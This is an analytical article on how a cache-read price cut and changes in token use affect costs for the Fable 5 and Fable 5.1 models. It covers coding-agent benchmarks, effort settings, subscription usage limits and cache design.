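The formula splits the change into two steps. The first replaces the old model's token use with the new model's at the old prices, which multiplies the bill by q. The second lowers the cache-read price for the new model's tokens, so r must be calculated from the new model's token use at the old prices.

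Suppose Fable 5.1 finishes the 50-turn job in 40 turns. At Fable 5's prices, 40 turns would cost $3.87 instead of $5.16, so q is 0.75. The cache-read share falls slightly, to 49%, because the session is shorter. The bill on Fable 5.1 is $2.45, 52% below the original $5.16. Part of that saving comes from Anthropic's price cut and the rest from using fewer turns.

Now suppose Fable 5.1 takes the same 50 turns but writes 1,000 tokens on each instead of 500. This raises q to 1.42 and lowers r to 46%. The Fable 5.1 bill is then $4.81, which is only 7% less than on Fable 5, instead of 40% less. Extra output reduces the saving especially sharply because it raises the bill directly and also shrinks the share of the bill that the price cut applies to.

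The bill rises once q exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × r). For Anthropic's typical workload, with r at one third, the break-even is 1.33, so Fable 5.1 can use a third more tokens by value before the customer pays more. For agentic workloads, with r at 60%, the break-even is 1.82. For a customer with no cache reads, any increase in token use raises the bill.

Extra turns raise the bill less than extra output does, because much of what they add is cheap cache reads. In the worked example, Fable 5 took 50 turns to do the job, and Fable 5.1 could take up to 78 and still cost slightly less.

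Measuring q takes many runs because agents vary a lot between identical runs. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Chen and Shi found that the same task with the same settings took anywhere from 7 to 18 turns. In the worked example, 7 turns on Fable 5 would cost $0.68 and 18 turns on Fable 5.1 would cost $1.15. Someone who compared only those two runs would conclude that the cheaper model had raised the bill by 70%.

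## Measured costs in coding agents

Three sets of figures, published between August 31 and September 7, 2026, compare what Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cost in coding agents. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that the cost of a benchmark task fell by 54%. The cost per turn fell by 38% in the Claude Code logs that paddo analyzed. In *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5*, Bray (2026) had both models build the same small application and found that Fable 5.1 cost about 2% more.

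All three give enough detail to separate the effect of token use from the effect of price. In the table, the price effect is the percentage by which cheaper cache reads reduce the cost of the tokens Fable 5.1 used.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 at the old cache-read price | Fable 5.1 | Token-use ratio | Price effect | Change in bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, per task | $5.84 | $4.99 | $2.68 | 0.85 | −46% | −54% |
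| paddo, per turn | $0.42 | $0.45 | $0.26 | 1.07 | −43% | −38% |
| Bray, per build | $6.88 | $8.58 | $7.00 | 1.25 | −18% | +2% |

The price cut alone lowered costs in all three cases. Differences in token use increased the saving in the first case, reduced it slightly in the second and cancelled it in the third.

### A benchmark at medium effort

Cognition runs the benchmark it used for the comparison and also makes Devin, a coding agent that can run on Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the benchmark's Extended version as 150 issues from real open-source projects, which an agent has to fix well enough for a maintainer to accept the change. Each score averages five attempts. If the cost figures come from the same runs, they cover about 750 runs per model, but Cognition doesn't give the number.

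The two models scored about the same at medium effort (62.8 for Fable 5 and 63.6 for Fable 5.1), so the lower bill didn't come from worse work. On a typical task, Fable 5.1 read about 3 million tokens from the cache, wrote about 21,000 tokens of output, and used about 70,000 tokens of what Cognition calls uncached input. The uncached tokens cost about $12 per million, close to the $12.50 price of a five-minute cache write, so most of them were probably new text that the agent was storing in the cache.

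At the old price, cache reads would have made up $3.08 of a $4.99 bill. At the new price they cost $0.77, and the other charges stay at $1.91. Cognition writes that "the savings come from new cache pricing", which is mostly right, because $2.31 of the $3.16 difference between the two models came from the price and $0.85 from lower token use. Cognition also updated Devin to take advantage of the new price, and it doesn't say whether both models ran in the same version of the same agent software, so some of the $0.85 could be due to the software and not the model.

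The choice of medium effort favors Fable 5.1, whose score peaks at that setting and falls below Fable 5's at higher ones. FrontierCode penalizes changes outside the scope of the task, such as an extra documentation update, and Fable 5.1 makes more of them at higher effort. Cognition does not report costs for high effort, the default in Claude Code.

### Why Devin users should expect less

In the same post, Cognition tells Devin's users to expect savings of only 10–25% on real work. If token use stayed the same, that would correspond to a cache-read share of 13–33%, compared with 62% on the benchmark. Cognition doesn't explain the gap, which could have several causes.

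The most likely explanation is that Devin doesn't do all its work on Fable. Its Fusion mode uses a frontier model for planning and review and cheaper models for the rest. Anthropic's cut doesn't affect the prices of those cheaper models. If Fable accounted for half of a customer's bill and that half fell by 46%, the whole bill would fall by 23%.

Real sessions also have interruptions. On FrontierCode, the agent works alone on one issue until it finishes. A Devin user might take 20 minutes to answer a question, and by then a five-minute cache has expired. Many everyday jobs are shorter than a hard benchmark task and involve less rereading. Cognition also sets its own prices for Devin and may not pass on the whole saving.

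Since Cognition has an interest in making Fable 5.1 look affordable, the lower forecast is more informative than the headline for Devin customers. The 54% figure is more relevant to developers who pay Anthropic directly and run an agent unattended for long periods.

### One developer's Claude Code logs

paddo took ten days of personal Claude Code transcripts and calculated what each turn would have cost at API list prices. The sample has 8,002 turns on Fable 5 and 1,245 on Fable 5.1, worth roughly $3,400 and $320. These are calculated values and not invoices.

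On Fable 5, cache reads made up 67% of the cost, cache writes about 20% and output 12%. The same tokens would have cost about 50% less at the new cache-read price. The price cut saved less on the Fable 5.1 turns, 43%, because cache reads were a smaller share of their cost.

Fable 5.1 wrote 22% more output per turn (1,207 tokens instead of 990), but that added only about one cent. Based on the rounded totals, the cost of cache writes and uncached input seems to have risen more, from about 8 cents per turn to 14, and makes up over half of the Fable 5.1 bill. This increase may come more from the work than from the model. The Fable 5.1 turns are from the first days after the release, and paddo mentions that two of those days involved creating new files. New sessions also have to store their context in the cache before they can reread it.

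The two groups of turns therefore cover different work, and the figures don't measure the cost of a completed task. Fable 5.1 could have needed more or fewer turns per task than Fable 5. At these rates, it would need about 60% more turns to cost as much per task as Fable 5.

A second developer's figures suggest that paddo's cache-read share was not unusual. *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a usage screen from the day Fable 5 came out, showing 57.6 million tokens of cache reads, 769,000 of cache writes, 64,000 of uncached input and 301,000 of output. Assuming five-minute cache writes, these tokens would cost about $83 at Fable 5's prices, with cache reads making up 69% of the total. They would cost 52% less at Fable 5.1's prices.

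### Two builds per model

Bray works at Firecrawl, a company that sells web search and data collection tools for AI agents. In the test, Claude Code had an open brief to build a meeting planner that works across time zones. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each built it twice, at high effort and in a sandbox that confined the agent's changes to one folder. All six builds passed the same seven tests.

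The two Fable models averaged 32 turns each and reread almost the same amount of context, about 2.1 million tokens per build. At the new price, this rereading cost $0.53 instead of $2.13, a saving of about $1.60. But Fable 5.1 wrote 79,000 tokens of output, compared with 59,000 for the other model, which added $1.01. Other charges, almost all of them one-hour cache writes at $20 per million tokens, rose by about $0.72. Together, the two increases were slightly larger than the saving.

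Bray puts the saving from the price cut at 15–30% of the bill. The average savings fall within that range, at 18% for the tokens Fable 5.1 used and 23% for those Fable 5 used.

The comparison between the models is much weaker, because the two Fable 5 builds differed so much. One reread 1.34 million cached tokens, so the other must have reread about 2.9 million. Bray reports that output cost between $2.17 and $3.99 per build. Given the averages, the $2.17 must be from a Fable 5 build, and output for the other Fable 5 build must have cost about $3.72. Output for each Fable 5.1 build cost between $3.90 and $4.00. Most of the apparent rise in output therefore comes from one Fable 5 build with unusually low output.

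In a separate test with three short prompts, Bray found that Fable 5.1 wrote 1.10 times as much output as Fable 5 the first time and 1.37 times as much the second, with nothing changed in between. One prompt, run three times on the same model, produced 3,980, 3,900 and 2,744 tokens. Bray concludes that "run-to-run variance here is as wide as the difference being measured". This concern applies at least as much to a comparison with only two builds per model, so the 12-cent difference in the averages is no evidence that Fable 5.1 costs more.

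The article also misstates the total cost. It gives $26.00 for all 57 runs, but the six builds alone add up to $51.42. Each build's cost is consistent with its token counts, so the $26.00 is probably either wrong or a total for the short prompts only.

### Larger samples

Three other comparisons from the first half of September help to fill in the picture.

In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested the models on 21 small, self-contained tasks in a web application built with Ruby on Rails. They describe the tasks as bug reports, security findings and feature requests written as a developer would file them. Each model attempted each task three times at its default effort. The 63 runs cost $146 on Fable 5 and $75 on Fable 5.1, or $2.32 and $1.19 per run, a fall of 49%. Fable 5.1 solved 58 and Fable 5 solved 57, so quality was again about the same.

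The post doesn't break down the cost by token type. The price cut alone could account for the whole fall in cost if cache reads were 65% of the bill, which is close to their share in paddo's logs. Fable 5.1 also finished faster, with a median of 5.4 minutes instead of 6.8, so it may have used fewer tokens. Kryukov and Petrov have published the raw runs, so it should be possible to check.

In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) ran Claude Code for the software security company Endor Labs on tasks that involve fixing old security flaws in real projects. Fable 5.1 completed 200 tasks for $672, or $3.36 each. The reported cost of about $417 for the 184 Fable 5 tasks with usable records, which would make the older model cheaper, is too low, because those tasks used 437 million tokens of cache reads, which alone cost $437 at Fable 5's list price. Compagna notes that Claude Code's built-in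 price data understated Fable 5's prices at the time.

The token counts are more useful. Per task, Fable 5.1 wrote 26% more output than Fable 5 but read 30% fewer tokens from the cache. At the old prices, output and cache reads together would have cost $3.61 on Fable 5 and $3.23 on Fable 5.1. The new cache-read price lowers the Fable 5.1 cost to $1.98. Calculating a full token-use ratio would also require Fable 5's cache writes, which Compagna doesn't report. Fable 5.1's total bill is available, and recalculating it at the old cache-read price gives a price effect of 27%.

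The cost comparison is imperfect because the two models ran on different versions of Claude Code and 16 Fable 5 runs stopped without leaving a cost record. If those runs were unusually long, the averages understate what Fable 5 used. Fable 5.1 also passed the functional tests more often, at 87% compared with 60% for Fable 5, after Compagna removed solutions that the models had memorized or copied. The saving per working solution is therefore larger than the saving per attempt.

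Anthropic's own figures come from CursorBench 3.2, a set of coding tasks from the company Cursor. Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, and would still have cost about 40% less at the old prices. That 40% reflects lower token use, and the new prices cut the remaining cost by about 44%. Cursor lists Fable 5 at high effort at $8.77 per task, so lower token use would reduce the cost to about $5.30, and the new prices would reduce it to about $2.90. The token savings depend on the lower effort setting, however.

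### Why the results differ

The next table breaks down what the Fable 5.1 bills would have been at the old prices. It leaves out the studies that don't provide a breakdown.

| | Cache reads | Output | Cache writes and uncached input | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 62% | 21% | 17% | −46% |
| paddo | 57% | 13% | 30% | −43% |
| Compagna | 36% | 34% | 30% | −27% |
| Bray | 25% | 46% | 29% | −18% |

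The clearest difference is in the amount of output. At the old prices, one output token cost as much as 50 cache reads. The agent on FrontierCode read about 145 cached tokens for every token it wrote, while the one building the meeting planner read only about 27. An agent repairing an existing project has to read a lot of code to change a few lines, but one building an application from nothing has to write all the code itself.

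Two of Compagna's examples suggest how much this matters within a single benchmark. In one, Fable 5.1 made 33 tool calls to fix an exposed error log, and the task cost $1.66. In another, it made 39 tool calls but had to rebuild a function of about 300 lines, and the task cost $7.77.

Session length matters too. The agent in paddo's logs reread roughly 250,000 tokens on each Fable 5.1 turn, almost four times as many as the one in Bray's builds. Paddo's logs come from everyday work, where a session can continue from one task to the next. Bray's agent started from an empty folder each time and stopped after about 32 turns.

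The price of cache writes has only a small effect on the saving, though Bray gives it as the reason the saving is modest. With five-minute writes at $12.50 per million tokens, the price effect in the builds would have been about 21% instead of 18%. If all of Cognition's uncached input had been one-hour writes, the price effect would have been 42% instead of 46%. Writes make up almost the same share of the bill in the last three rows of the table, but the price effect ranges from 18% to 43%.

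Effort also affects the amount of output. Cognition used medium effort and Bray used high, which probably explains some of the gap between their results. Cursor measured $5.44 per task for Fable 5.1 at low effort and $17.28 at max on a later version of its benchmark. At max effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite the cheaper cache reads.

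### How well the figures support Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic's 25% and 45% figures probably hold token use constant, so they should be compared with the price effect, not the total change in the bill. The evidence for 45% is good on that basis, since the price effect was 46% on FrontierCode and 43% in paddo's logs, two very different samples. But 45% doesn't look like an upper limit, because the tokens that paddo and Willison used on Fable 5 would have cost 50% and 52% less at the new price. It makes more sense as an average for the heavily cached group, which is how Anthropic presents it in its chart.

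These measurements don't directly test the 25% figure, because it also covers office work and other uses. Compagna's 27% and Bray's 18% are near it, but both come from coding agents that called tools over dozens of turns. They are better evidence that agentic work doesn't automatically produce the larger saving. A customer whose agent writes a lot of new code should plan for a saving closer to 25% than 45%, before accounting for any change in token use.

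The change in token use is harder to predict. The ratio was 0.85 on FrontierCode, 1.07 per turn in paddo's logs and 1.25 in Bray's builds, but only the FrontierCode figure comes from many runs on identical tasks. At medium or default effort, bills fell by about half on both of the large benchmarks with reliable totals. That is a bigger drop than Anthropic promised, so a general rise in coding costs at those settings is unlikely.

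Customers cannot predict their own bills from these studies. All the studies use list prices, which exclude negotiated discounts and the batch rate, and most measure an agent working without interruption on a task with a clear end. A company's monthly bill also depends on how many tasks its staff start, how often they leave a session idle and how many attempts they throw away. If a bill falls by 30% from August to October, the customer needs the token counts for both months to know whether the price cut or lower usage caused the drop.

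## Effort settings, token use and subscription limits

The coding bills that fell by about half were for agents running at medium or default effort. At max effort, Fable 5.1 can cost more than Fable 5 despite the cheaper cache reads. Subscribers who draw on a usage limit may not benefit from the price cut at any setting.

### How effort changes the bill

Fable 5.1 always thinks before it answers, and its thinking tokens are billed as output, at $50 per million. Bray notes that developers can't turn thinking off or give it a token budget, so the effort setting is the only way to control it.

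According to the *Effort* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the effort setting applies to every token the model writes, not just its thinking, and the model makes fewer and shorter tool calls at lower levels. Higher effort therefore brings more turns, which add cache reads and cache writes as well as output. The model still thinks at low effort if a problem is hard enough, so the setting isn't a fixed budget.

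These costs grow together on Cursor's coding benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI describes the tasks as ambiguous, multi-file jobs from real sessions in Cursor's editor. The table gives Cursor's figures for Fable 5.1 on CursorBench 4.0 and splits the cost per task into output and everything else. This split is correct only if Cursor's token column counts just output, which is almost certain because an agent would read far more than 35,000 tokens in 51 steps.

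| Effort | Score | Steps | Output tokens | Output cost | Other token costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.1% | 51 | 34,795 | $1.74 | $3.70 | $5.44 |
| Medium | 46.8% | 63 | 45,411 | $2.27 | $4.78 | $7.05 |
| High | 49.2% | 77 | 58,438 | $2.92 | $6.16 | $9.08 |
| Xhigh | 51.6% | 101 | 87,294 | $4.36 | $8.65 | $13.01 |
| Max | 51.8% | 128 | 117,236 | $5.86 | $11.42 | $17.28 |

Raising effort from low to max adds $11.84 to the bill, of which output accounts for $4.12. Most of the increase is the cost of storing and rereading context across 2.5 times as many steps. Output per step rises by only a third, from about 680 tokens to 920, so on this benchmark higher effort mainly makes the agent take more steps.

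On a single prompt with no tools, the extra effort can go almost entirely into thinking. Bray gave both models three such prompts at max effort. Fable 5 used 4,205 tokens for thinking and 3,522 for the visible replies, while Fable 5.1 used 6,725 and 3,301. Fable 5.1's output cost 30% more for slightly less visible text. The sample is small, and identical runs varied a lot, but the comparison illustrates why asking for a shorter answer may not lower the bill much.

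Anthropic's prompting guide, quoted by paddo, warns that at xhigh and especially max effort, Fable 5.1 may draft much of a long document in its thinking and then write it out again in the reply. A 10,000-token report that costs $0.50 to write once could then cost about $1.00. Anthropic recommends high effort instead for such requests. The guide also warns that Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole file instead of editing part of it. In paddo's logs, full rewrites or new files made up 44% of file operations on Fable 5.1 and 16% on Fable 5, though some of that difference came from work that required new files.

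### The Artificial Analysis test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates an Intelligence Index from tests that include science questions, coding and office work. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and cost $3.76 per task, while Fable 5 scored 62 and cost $3.14. The company attributes the 20% increase in cost to Fable 5.1 writing about 1.7 times as many output tokens. It estimates that the price cut saved about $1.40 per task.

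At the old prices, Fable 5.1's tokens would have cost 64% more than Fable 5's. Cheaper cache reads cut that cost by 27%, enough to offset an increase in token use of up to 37%, measured at those prices. The actual increase was 64%, so Fable 5.1 still cost more than Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis' tests must use substantial caching, although Bray attributes the higher cost partly to their using "almost no caching". If a 75% cut saved $1.40, the cache reads would have cost about $1.87 at the old price, or 36% of $5.16. At $1.00 per million tokens, that is nearly 1.9 million tokens of reused context per task. The saving came mostly from the agentic tests in the index, where cache reads make up most of the input. At the new price, the same reads cost about $0.47, or 12% of the Fable 5.1 bill, so they are easy to overlook.

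The corrected price effect of 27% is close to Anthropic's 25% estimate for typical workloads. The two companies' headline figures differ because Anthropic used default effort and probably held token use constant, while Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort and counted the tokens each one used.

Some articles give the cost of Fable 5.1 as $3.69 instead of $3.76, which makes the increase 18%. The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis' live model page, and paddo quoted it on September 3, so Artificial Analysis must have revised the result within two days. The output token count for the whole index also fell, from 143.7 million to 140 million, which suggests that Artificial Analysis reran or recounted some tests. Anthropic's prices didn't change in between.

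Bray lists the live page's figures for all five effort levels. The last column gives each level's extra cost per extra point, which is approximate because the scores are whole numbers.

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58 | $0.77 | |
| Medium | 60 | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| High | 62 | $1.43 | $0.22 |
| Xhigh | 65 | $2.65 | $0.41 |
| Max | 66 | $3.69 | $1.04 |

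At high effort, Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5's max-effort score at 54% lower cost. Some of that saving comes from the lower effort setting, since Fable 5 would presumably also have cost less at high effort. Still, at least on these tests, a customer who wants Fable 5's best results can get them from Fable 5.1 without paying for max effort.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index, so later costs aren't comparable with these. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which uses version 4.3.2, lists Fable 5.1 at $2.37 per task at low effort and $7.63 at max. On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis reports $4.47 at low effort and $10.85 at xhigh. Token prices stayed the same, so the increases must come from the tests. Fable 5.1 scored no better at max effort than at xhigh on either version. But at low effort it scored 12 points below xhigh on version 5.0, compared with 7 points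 in September, so low effort may be worse value on harder work.

### What low and medium effort save

Anthropic's best evidence for its effort claim is the CursorBench 3.2 result from Martin, in which Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. How much of that saving comes from lower prices and how much from using fewer tokens depends heavily on using high effort as the baseline. Cursor also published Fable 5's results at medium and low effort, so the table compares each Fable 5 setting with Fable 5.1 at low effort, which costs about $2.90 per task and would have cost $5.30 at the old prices.

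| Fable 5 setting | Fable 5 score | Fable 5 cost | Saved by lower token use | Saved by the price cut | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66.5% | $8.77 | $3.50 | $2.40 | 67% |
| Medium | 65.2% | $6.80 | $1.50 | $2.40 | 57% |
| Low | 62.1% | $4.46 | −$0.80 | $2.40 | 35% |

Compared with Fable 5 at high effort, about 60% of Fable 5.1's saving comes from lower token use and 40% from lower prices. Compared with medium effort, the proportions are reversed. Medium is arguably the fairer baseline, because Fable 5 scored only 1.3 points lower at medium than at high, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. Fable 5 customers could already have saved 22% by switching from high to medium.

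A customer who switches from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and stays at low effort gets a better score but uses about 18% more tokens, weighted by price. The bill still falls by about a third, entirely because of the price cut. This fits Anthropic's advice in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* to retest every effort level when switching, since the same level doesn't mean the same amount of thinking on both models.

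According to the guide, Fable 5.1 at medium effort roughly matches Fable 5 at lower cost. When Cognition ran both models at medium, the price cut accounted for almost three quarters of the saving. A customer who also moves from high to medium effort saves more tokens. On CursorBench 4.0, that step lowers the cost of Fable 5.1 by 22%, and going down to low effort lowers it by 40%. On the September version of the Intelligence Index, the reductions are 30% and 46%. Prices are the same at every effort level, so these savings come entirely from using fewer tokens. Scores also fall on both benchmarks, by about two points at medium and four at low.

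Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, isolates the effect of effort on thinking. Fable 5.1 answered without tools, so it had little or no context to reread, and the new cache-read price can hardly have affected the cost. Martin reports about 53% correct at low effort for $0.30 per question, and about 61% at max for $2.23. If output tokens accounted for the whole cost, the model wrote about 6,000 tokens per question at low effort and 45,000 at max. Going from xhigh to max cost 46% more and added half a point, which Martin notes is within the normal variation between runs.

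Higher effort is worth more on some difficult tasks. Martin reports that on FrontierCode Diamond, the 50 hardest problems in the FrontierCode coding benchmark, Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task and 30.9% at max effort for $19.00. Choosing low effort there would save 72% but reduce the score by almost two thirds. Low effort is therefore most attractive for work that the model already does well.

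The top setting has since become even more expensive, although Fable 5.2's token prices are a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. On CursorBench 4.1, Cursor measured Fable 5.2 at $17.84 per task at xhigh and $48.11 at max, where it scored 2.5 points higher. The agent took 122 steps at xhigh and 295 at max. Anthropic recommends max effort on Fable 5.2 only for measuring the most the model can do and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter.

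### Which plans get the discount

API developers can see changes in token use on their bills, but many individual users pay a monthly fee for a plan with usage limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out the rules, which are the same for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Plan | How the customer pays for Fable 5.1 | Does the price cut apply? |
|---|---|---|
| API and usage-based Enterprise | API rates | Yes |
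| Pro and standard seats on Team or older seat-based Enterprise plans | Prepaid usage credits | Yes |
| Max, Ultra and premium seats | Usage limits first, then optional credits | Only to credits |
| Free | Not available | No |

Usage credits pay for work beyond what a plan includes, and claudefa.st reports that Anthropic charges them at API rates, including the $0.25 cache reads. A Pro subscriber therefore gets the discount but has to pay for all Fable use on top of the $20 monthly fee, as Notebookcheck pointed out at launch. Someone on a Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month, can use Fable without paying extra until the limit runs out. (The name of the plan has nothing to do with max effort.)

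Max, Ultra and premium-seat customers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models. Use of other Claude models counts toward the same limit. Customers who reach the Fable limit can buy credits or switch to another model. Anthropic says Fable uses up the limits faster than its other models do, but doesn't publish the rate.

The 50% rule predates the price cut. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because of concerns about computing capacity, then announced in July that the model would stay in the Max and Team Premium plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave Pro and Team Standard customers a one-time $100 credit for Fable 5 but offered no equivalent for Fable 5.1.

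### How token use affects a limit

A lower API price doesn't necessarily make a subscription's usage limit last longer. If Anthropic still counts a cache read as heavily as before, using more tokens will exhaust the limit sooner. Anthropic tells users on its support pages that higher effort settings use more tokens and reach the limits faster, while low and medium make them last longer.

The size of the effect depends on how the limit weights each kind of token. If the weights follow the old API prices, the increase that Artificial Analysis measured at max effort would let a subscriber complete 39% fewer tasks before reaching the limit. In everyday work, which mostly uses default settings, the drop could be much smaller, at about 7% fewer turns based on paddo's logs.

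If the limit instead follows the new prices, max effort would still mean 16% fewer tasks, but paddo could take about 60% more turns than on Fable 5. If cache reads don't count toward the limit at all, the price cut wouldn't affect it, and the extra output and cache writes in paddo's logs would reduce the number of turns by more than a quarter. Some of those extra writes probably came from the work paddo was doing rather than from the model.

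There is little evidence about the formula. paddo quotes an Anthropic support article that says later turns in Claude Code are "billed at the much cheaper cache-read rate". This suggests that the limits count cached tokens at a reduced rate, but the article doesn't give that rate. A daily.dev summary of a user's bug report describes one theory that cache reads counted at the full input rate and another, based on data users had collected, that they didn't count at all. The report predates the Fable models, so neither theory may describe how Anthropic measured Fable use in September.

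### Complaints about limits

Within two days of the release, users on Reddit's r/ClaudeAI reported that Fable 5.1 used up the five-hour limit on their Max plans in as little as 15–20 minutes, according to paddo. One said two hours of work had used 40% of the weekly Fable allowance on the larger Max plan.

The most detailed report came from a user with two accounts. In one test, five subagents, or agents working in parallel on parts of a task, used up a five-hour limit in 16 minutes at high effort. In another, eight subagents did so in eight minutes. These times are less surprising given that the subagents' combined working time was about 80 minutes in the first test and 64 in the second. The same user estimated that subscribers might get only a third or a quarter of their previous time on Fable. The published tests don't support such a large increase in tokens per task. Even the max-effort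 comparison shows a rise of 64% by value. Time is also a poor measure of what a subscriber gets, because a faster model can do the same work but reach the limit in fewer minutes.

These reports are anecdotes from people who had a reason to complain, and paddo says most users who ran out within about 15 minutes had raised the effort setting. People made similar complaints before any Fable model existed. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug [Update]* (2026) described Max subscribers using up five-hour limits within one or two hours, on work that had previously caused no trouble. The complaints alone therefore can't establish that Fable 5.1 was the cause, although higher token use makes it plausible for people working at max effort.

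A temporary increase in usage limits also complicates comparisons with earlier in the summer. Willison quotes a July announcement that Anthropic would keep Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher than usual through July 19. Users who remember getting more done in early July may be remembering the effect of those higher limits.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have permanently raised the Fable allowance to make up for the new model's token use. Its support page listed the 50% ceiling before Fable 5.2 launched and still listed it afterwards. The later version adds the Ultra plan and mentions extra Fable usage for subscribers on eligible paid plans, but only for a limited time after the launch.

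Subscribers can check the effect on their own work, because Fable 5 is still available and the usage settings show how much of each limit they have used. They would need to run the same tasks several times on both models at the same effort level, with nothing else using the account. Repeating the test with long, heavily cached sessions and with short prompts that produce a lot of output would also give a rough idea of how much cache reads count toward the limits.

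## What the new price changes in the design of agents

On Fable 5.1, rereading stored context costs a quarter of what it did on Fable 5, but storing it costs the same. Developers who tuned their agents to the old prices may need to revise rules such as when to summarize a long session. The examples below use a session with 200,000 tokens of context, and the table shows what it costs to send that context to the model once.

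| Billed as | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Uncached input | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Five-minute cache write | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| One-hour cache write | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The ratios between these prices are the same on Fable 5.2 as on Fable 5.1.

The price cut hardly changes when caching is worthwhile. Caching pays for itself after the same number of reads as before. When reuse is uncertain, five-minute storage is worth the money if the chance of reusing the context is at least 28% on Fable 5 or 26% on Fable 5.1.

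### The cost of a missed cache

If the stored context has expired or no longer matches, the agent has to store it again for $2.50. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable and Mythos Pricing*, calculated that a miss costs as much as 50 reads on Fable 5.1, compared with 12.5 on other Claude models at the time. With one-hour writes, a miss costs as much as 80 reads on Fable 5.1, compared with 20 on the other models.

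Avoiding a cache miss on a 200,000-token context saves $2.45 on Fable 5.1, up from $2.30 on Fable 5. Aleinikov's conclusion that a high hit rate is worth four times as much on Fable 5.1 is true only relative to the price of a read. But a miss now increases the bill by a much larger percentage. Over 50 turns, a single miss raises the cost of the context from $10.00 to $12.30 on Fable 5, an increase of 23%. On Fable 5.1, it nearly doubles the cost, from $2.50 to $4.95.

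The table lists common causes and remedies from Anthropic's caching guide and Martin.

| Cause | What the agent must store again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions change or appear in a different order | Everything | Keep the list fixed and add new tools in a later message |
| The system instructions contain a timestamp or changing ID | System instructions and messages | Move the changing text to the end of the prompt |
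| The developer turns web search or citations on or off | System instructions and messages | Choose the setting before the session starts |
| The developer changes the tool-choice setting | Messages | Keep the setting constant |
| A tool call or subagent takes longer than the cache lifetime | Everything | Use a one-hour cache or keep the five-minute one alive |

In a long session, even a partial cache miss is expensive. If the tools and system instructions take up 20,000 of the 200,000 tokens, losing only the messages from the cache still costs about $2.26.

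Some causes of cache misses are hard to spot. The programming languages Swift and Go can put the fields of a tool call in a different order each time, which breaks the match even though the content is the same. A developer can also place the cache marker on a block that changes with every request, so the agent pays for a new cache write on every turn and never reads from the cache. A gateway, which is software that passes a company's requests on to the model provider, can also remove the cache markers. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the whole history is then billed as uncached input, which would cost $2.00 per turn in this example.

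Long turns can also cause cache misses. Anthropic's system looks for stored context at most 20 positions back from each marker, so a turn that adds more than 20 blocks can leave the last stored entry out of reach. A second marker closer to that entry solves the problem. Anthropic's diagnostic tool compares consecutive requests and reports where they first differ.

### Five minutes or one hour

An agent may have to wait an hour for a slow test or for a person to answer a question. The developer can pay for one-hour storage from the start, keep a five-minute cache from expiring by rereading it about 12 times, or let it expire. The table shows the extra cost of each choice compared with a session without a pause.

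| Choice | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour storage | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Five-minute storage, kept alive | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Five-minute storage, allowed to expire | $2.30 | $2.45 |

Keeping the cache alive is the cheapest choice on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5, it was the most expensive, and one-hour storage was the cheapest.

For other pauses, the comparison depends on how many reads the $1.50 premium for a one-hour cache would buy. On Fable 5 it would buy 7.5, enough to keep a five-minute cache alive for just under 40 minutes of waiting. On Fable 5.1 it would buy 30, enough for two and a half hours. The waiting time can be spread over several pauses, because each use of a one-hour cache restarts its timer. If a single pause lasts more than about an hour on Fable 5, or four hours on Fable 5.1, it is better to let a five-minute cache expire.

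Anthropic's guide recommends one-hour storage for gaps of more than five minutes, whatever the model. This is simpler, but often not the cheapest option on Fable 5.1. The guide also explains how to keep a cache alive by sending a request with the maximum reply length set to zero. The model reads the prompt and writes nothing, so the customer pays for the read and a few tokens of placeholder text. The cache marker has to come before the placeholder, and the effort and thinking settings should match the real requests.

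Keeping the cache alive requires a timer that runs while the agent waits. Without one, one-hour storage is still worthwhile if the agent is likely to pause for between five minutes and an hour after its context has grown large. With five-minute storage, the customer would pay $2.45 for the miss instead of $1.50 for the longer storage. The customer has to choose before the pause, because a request that reads a five-minute entry renews it for only five minutes, even if the request asks for an hour.

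Claude Code uses one-hour storage for the main conversation when a subscriber is within their plan's included usage. It defaults to five minutes for API customers, subscribers spending usage credits, and all subagents. Users can change either default.

### Summarizing or rereading

Compaction costs money up front but leaves fewer tokens to reread on each later turn. The next table shows the cost of replacing all 200,000 tokens with a 20,000-token summary.

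| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the old context once more | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Writing the summary | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Storing the summary | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total cost | $1.45 | $1.30 |
| Saving per later turn | $0.18 | $0.045 |
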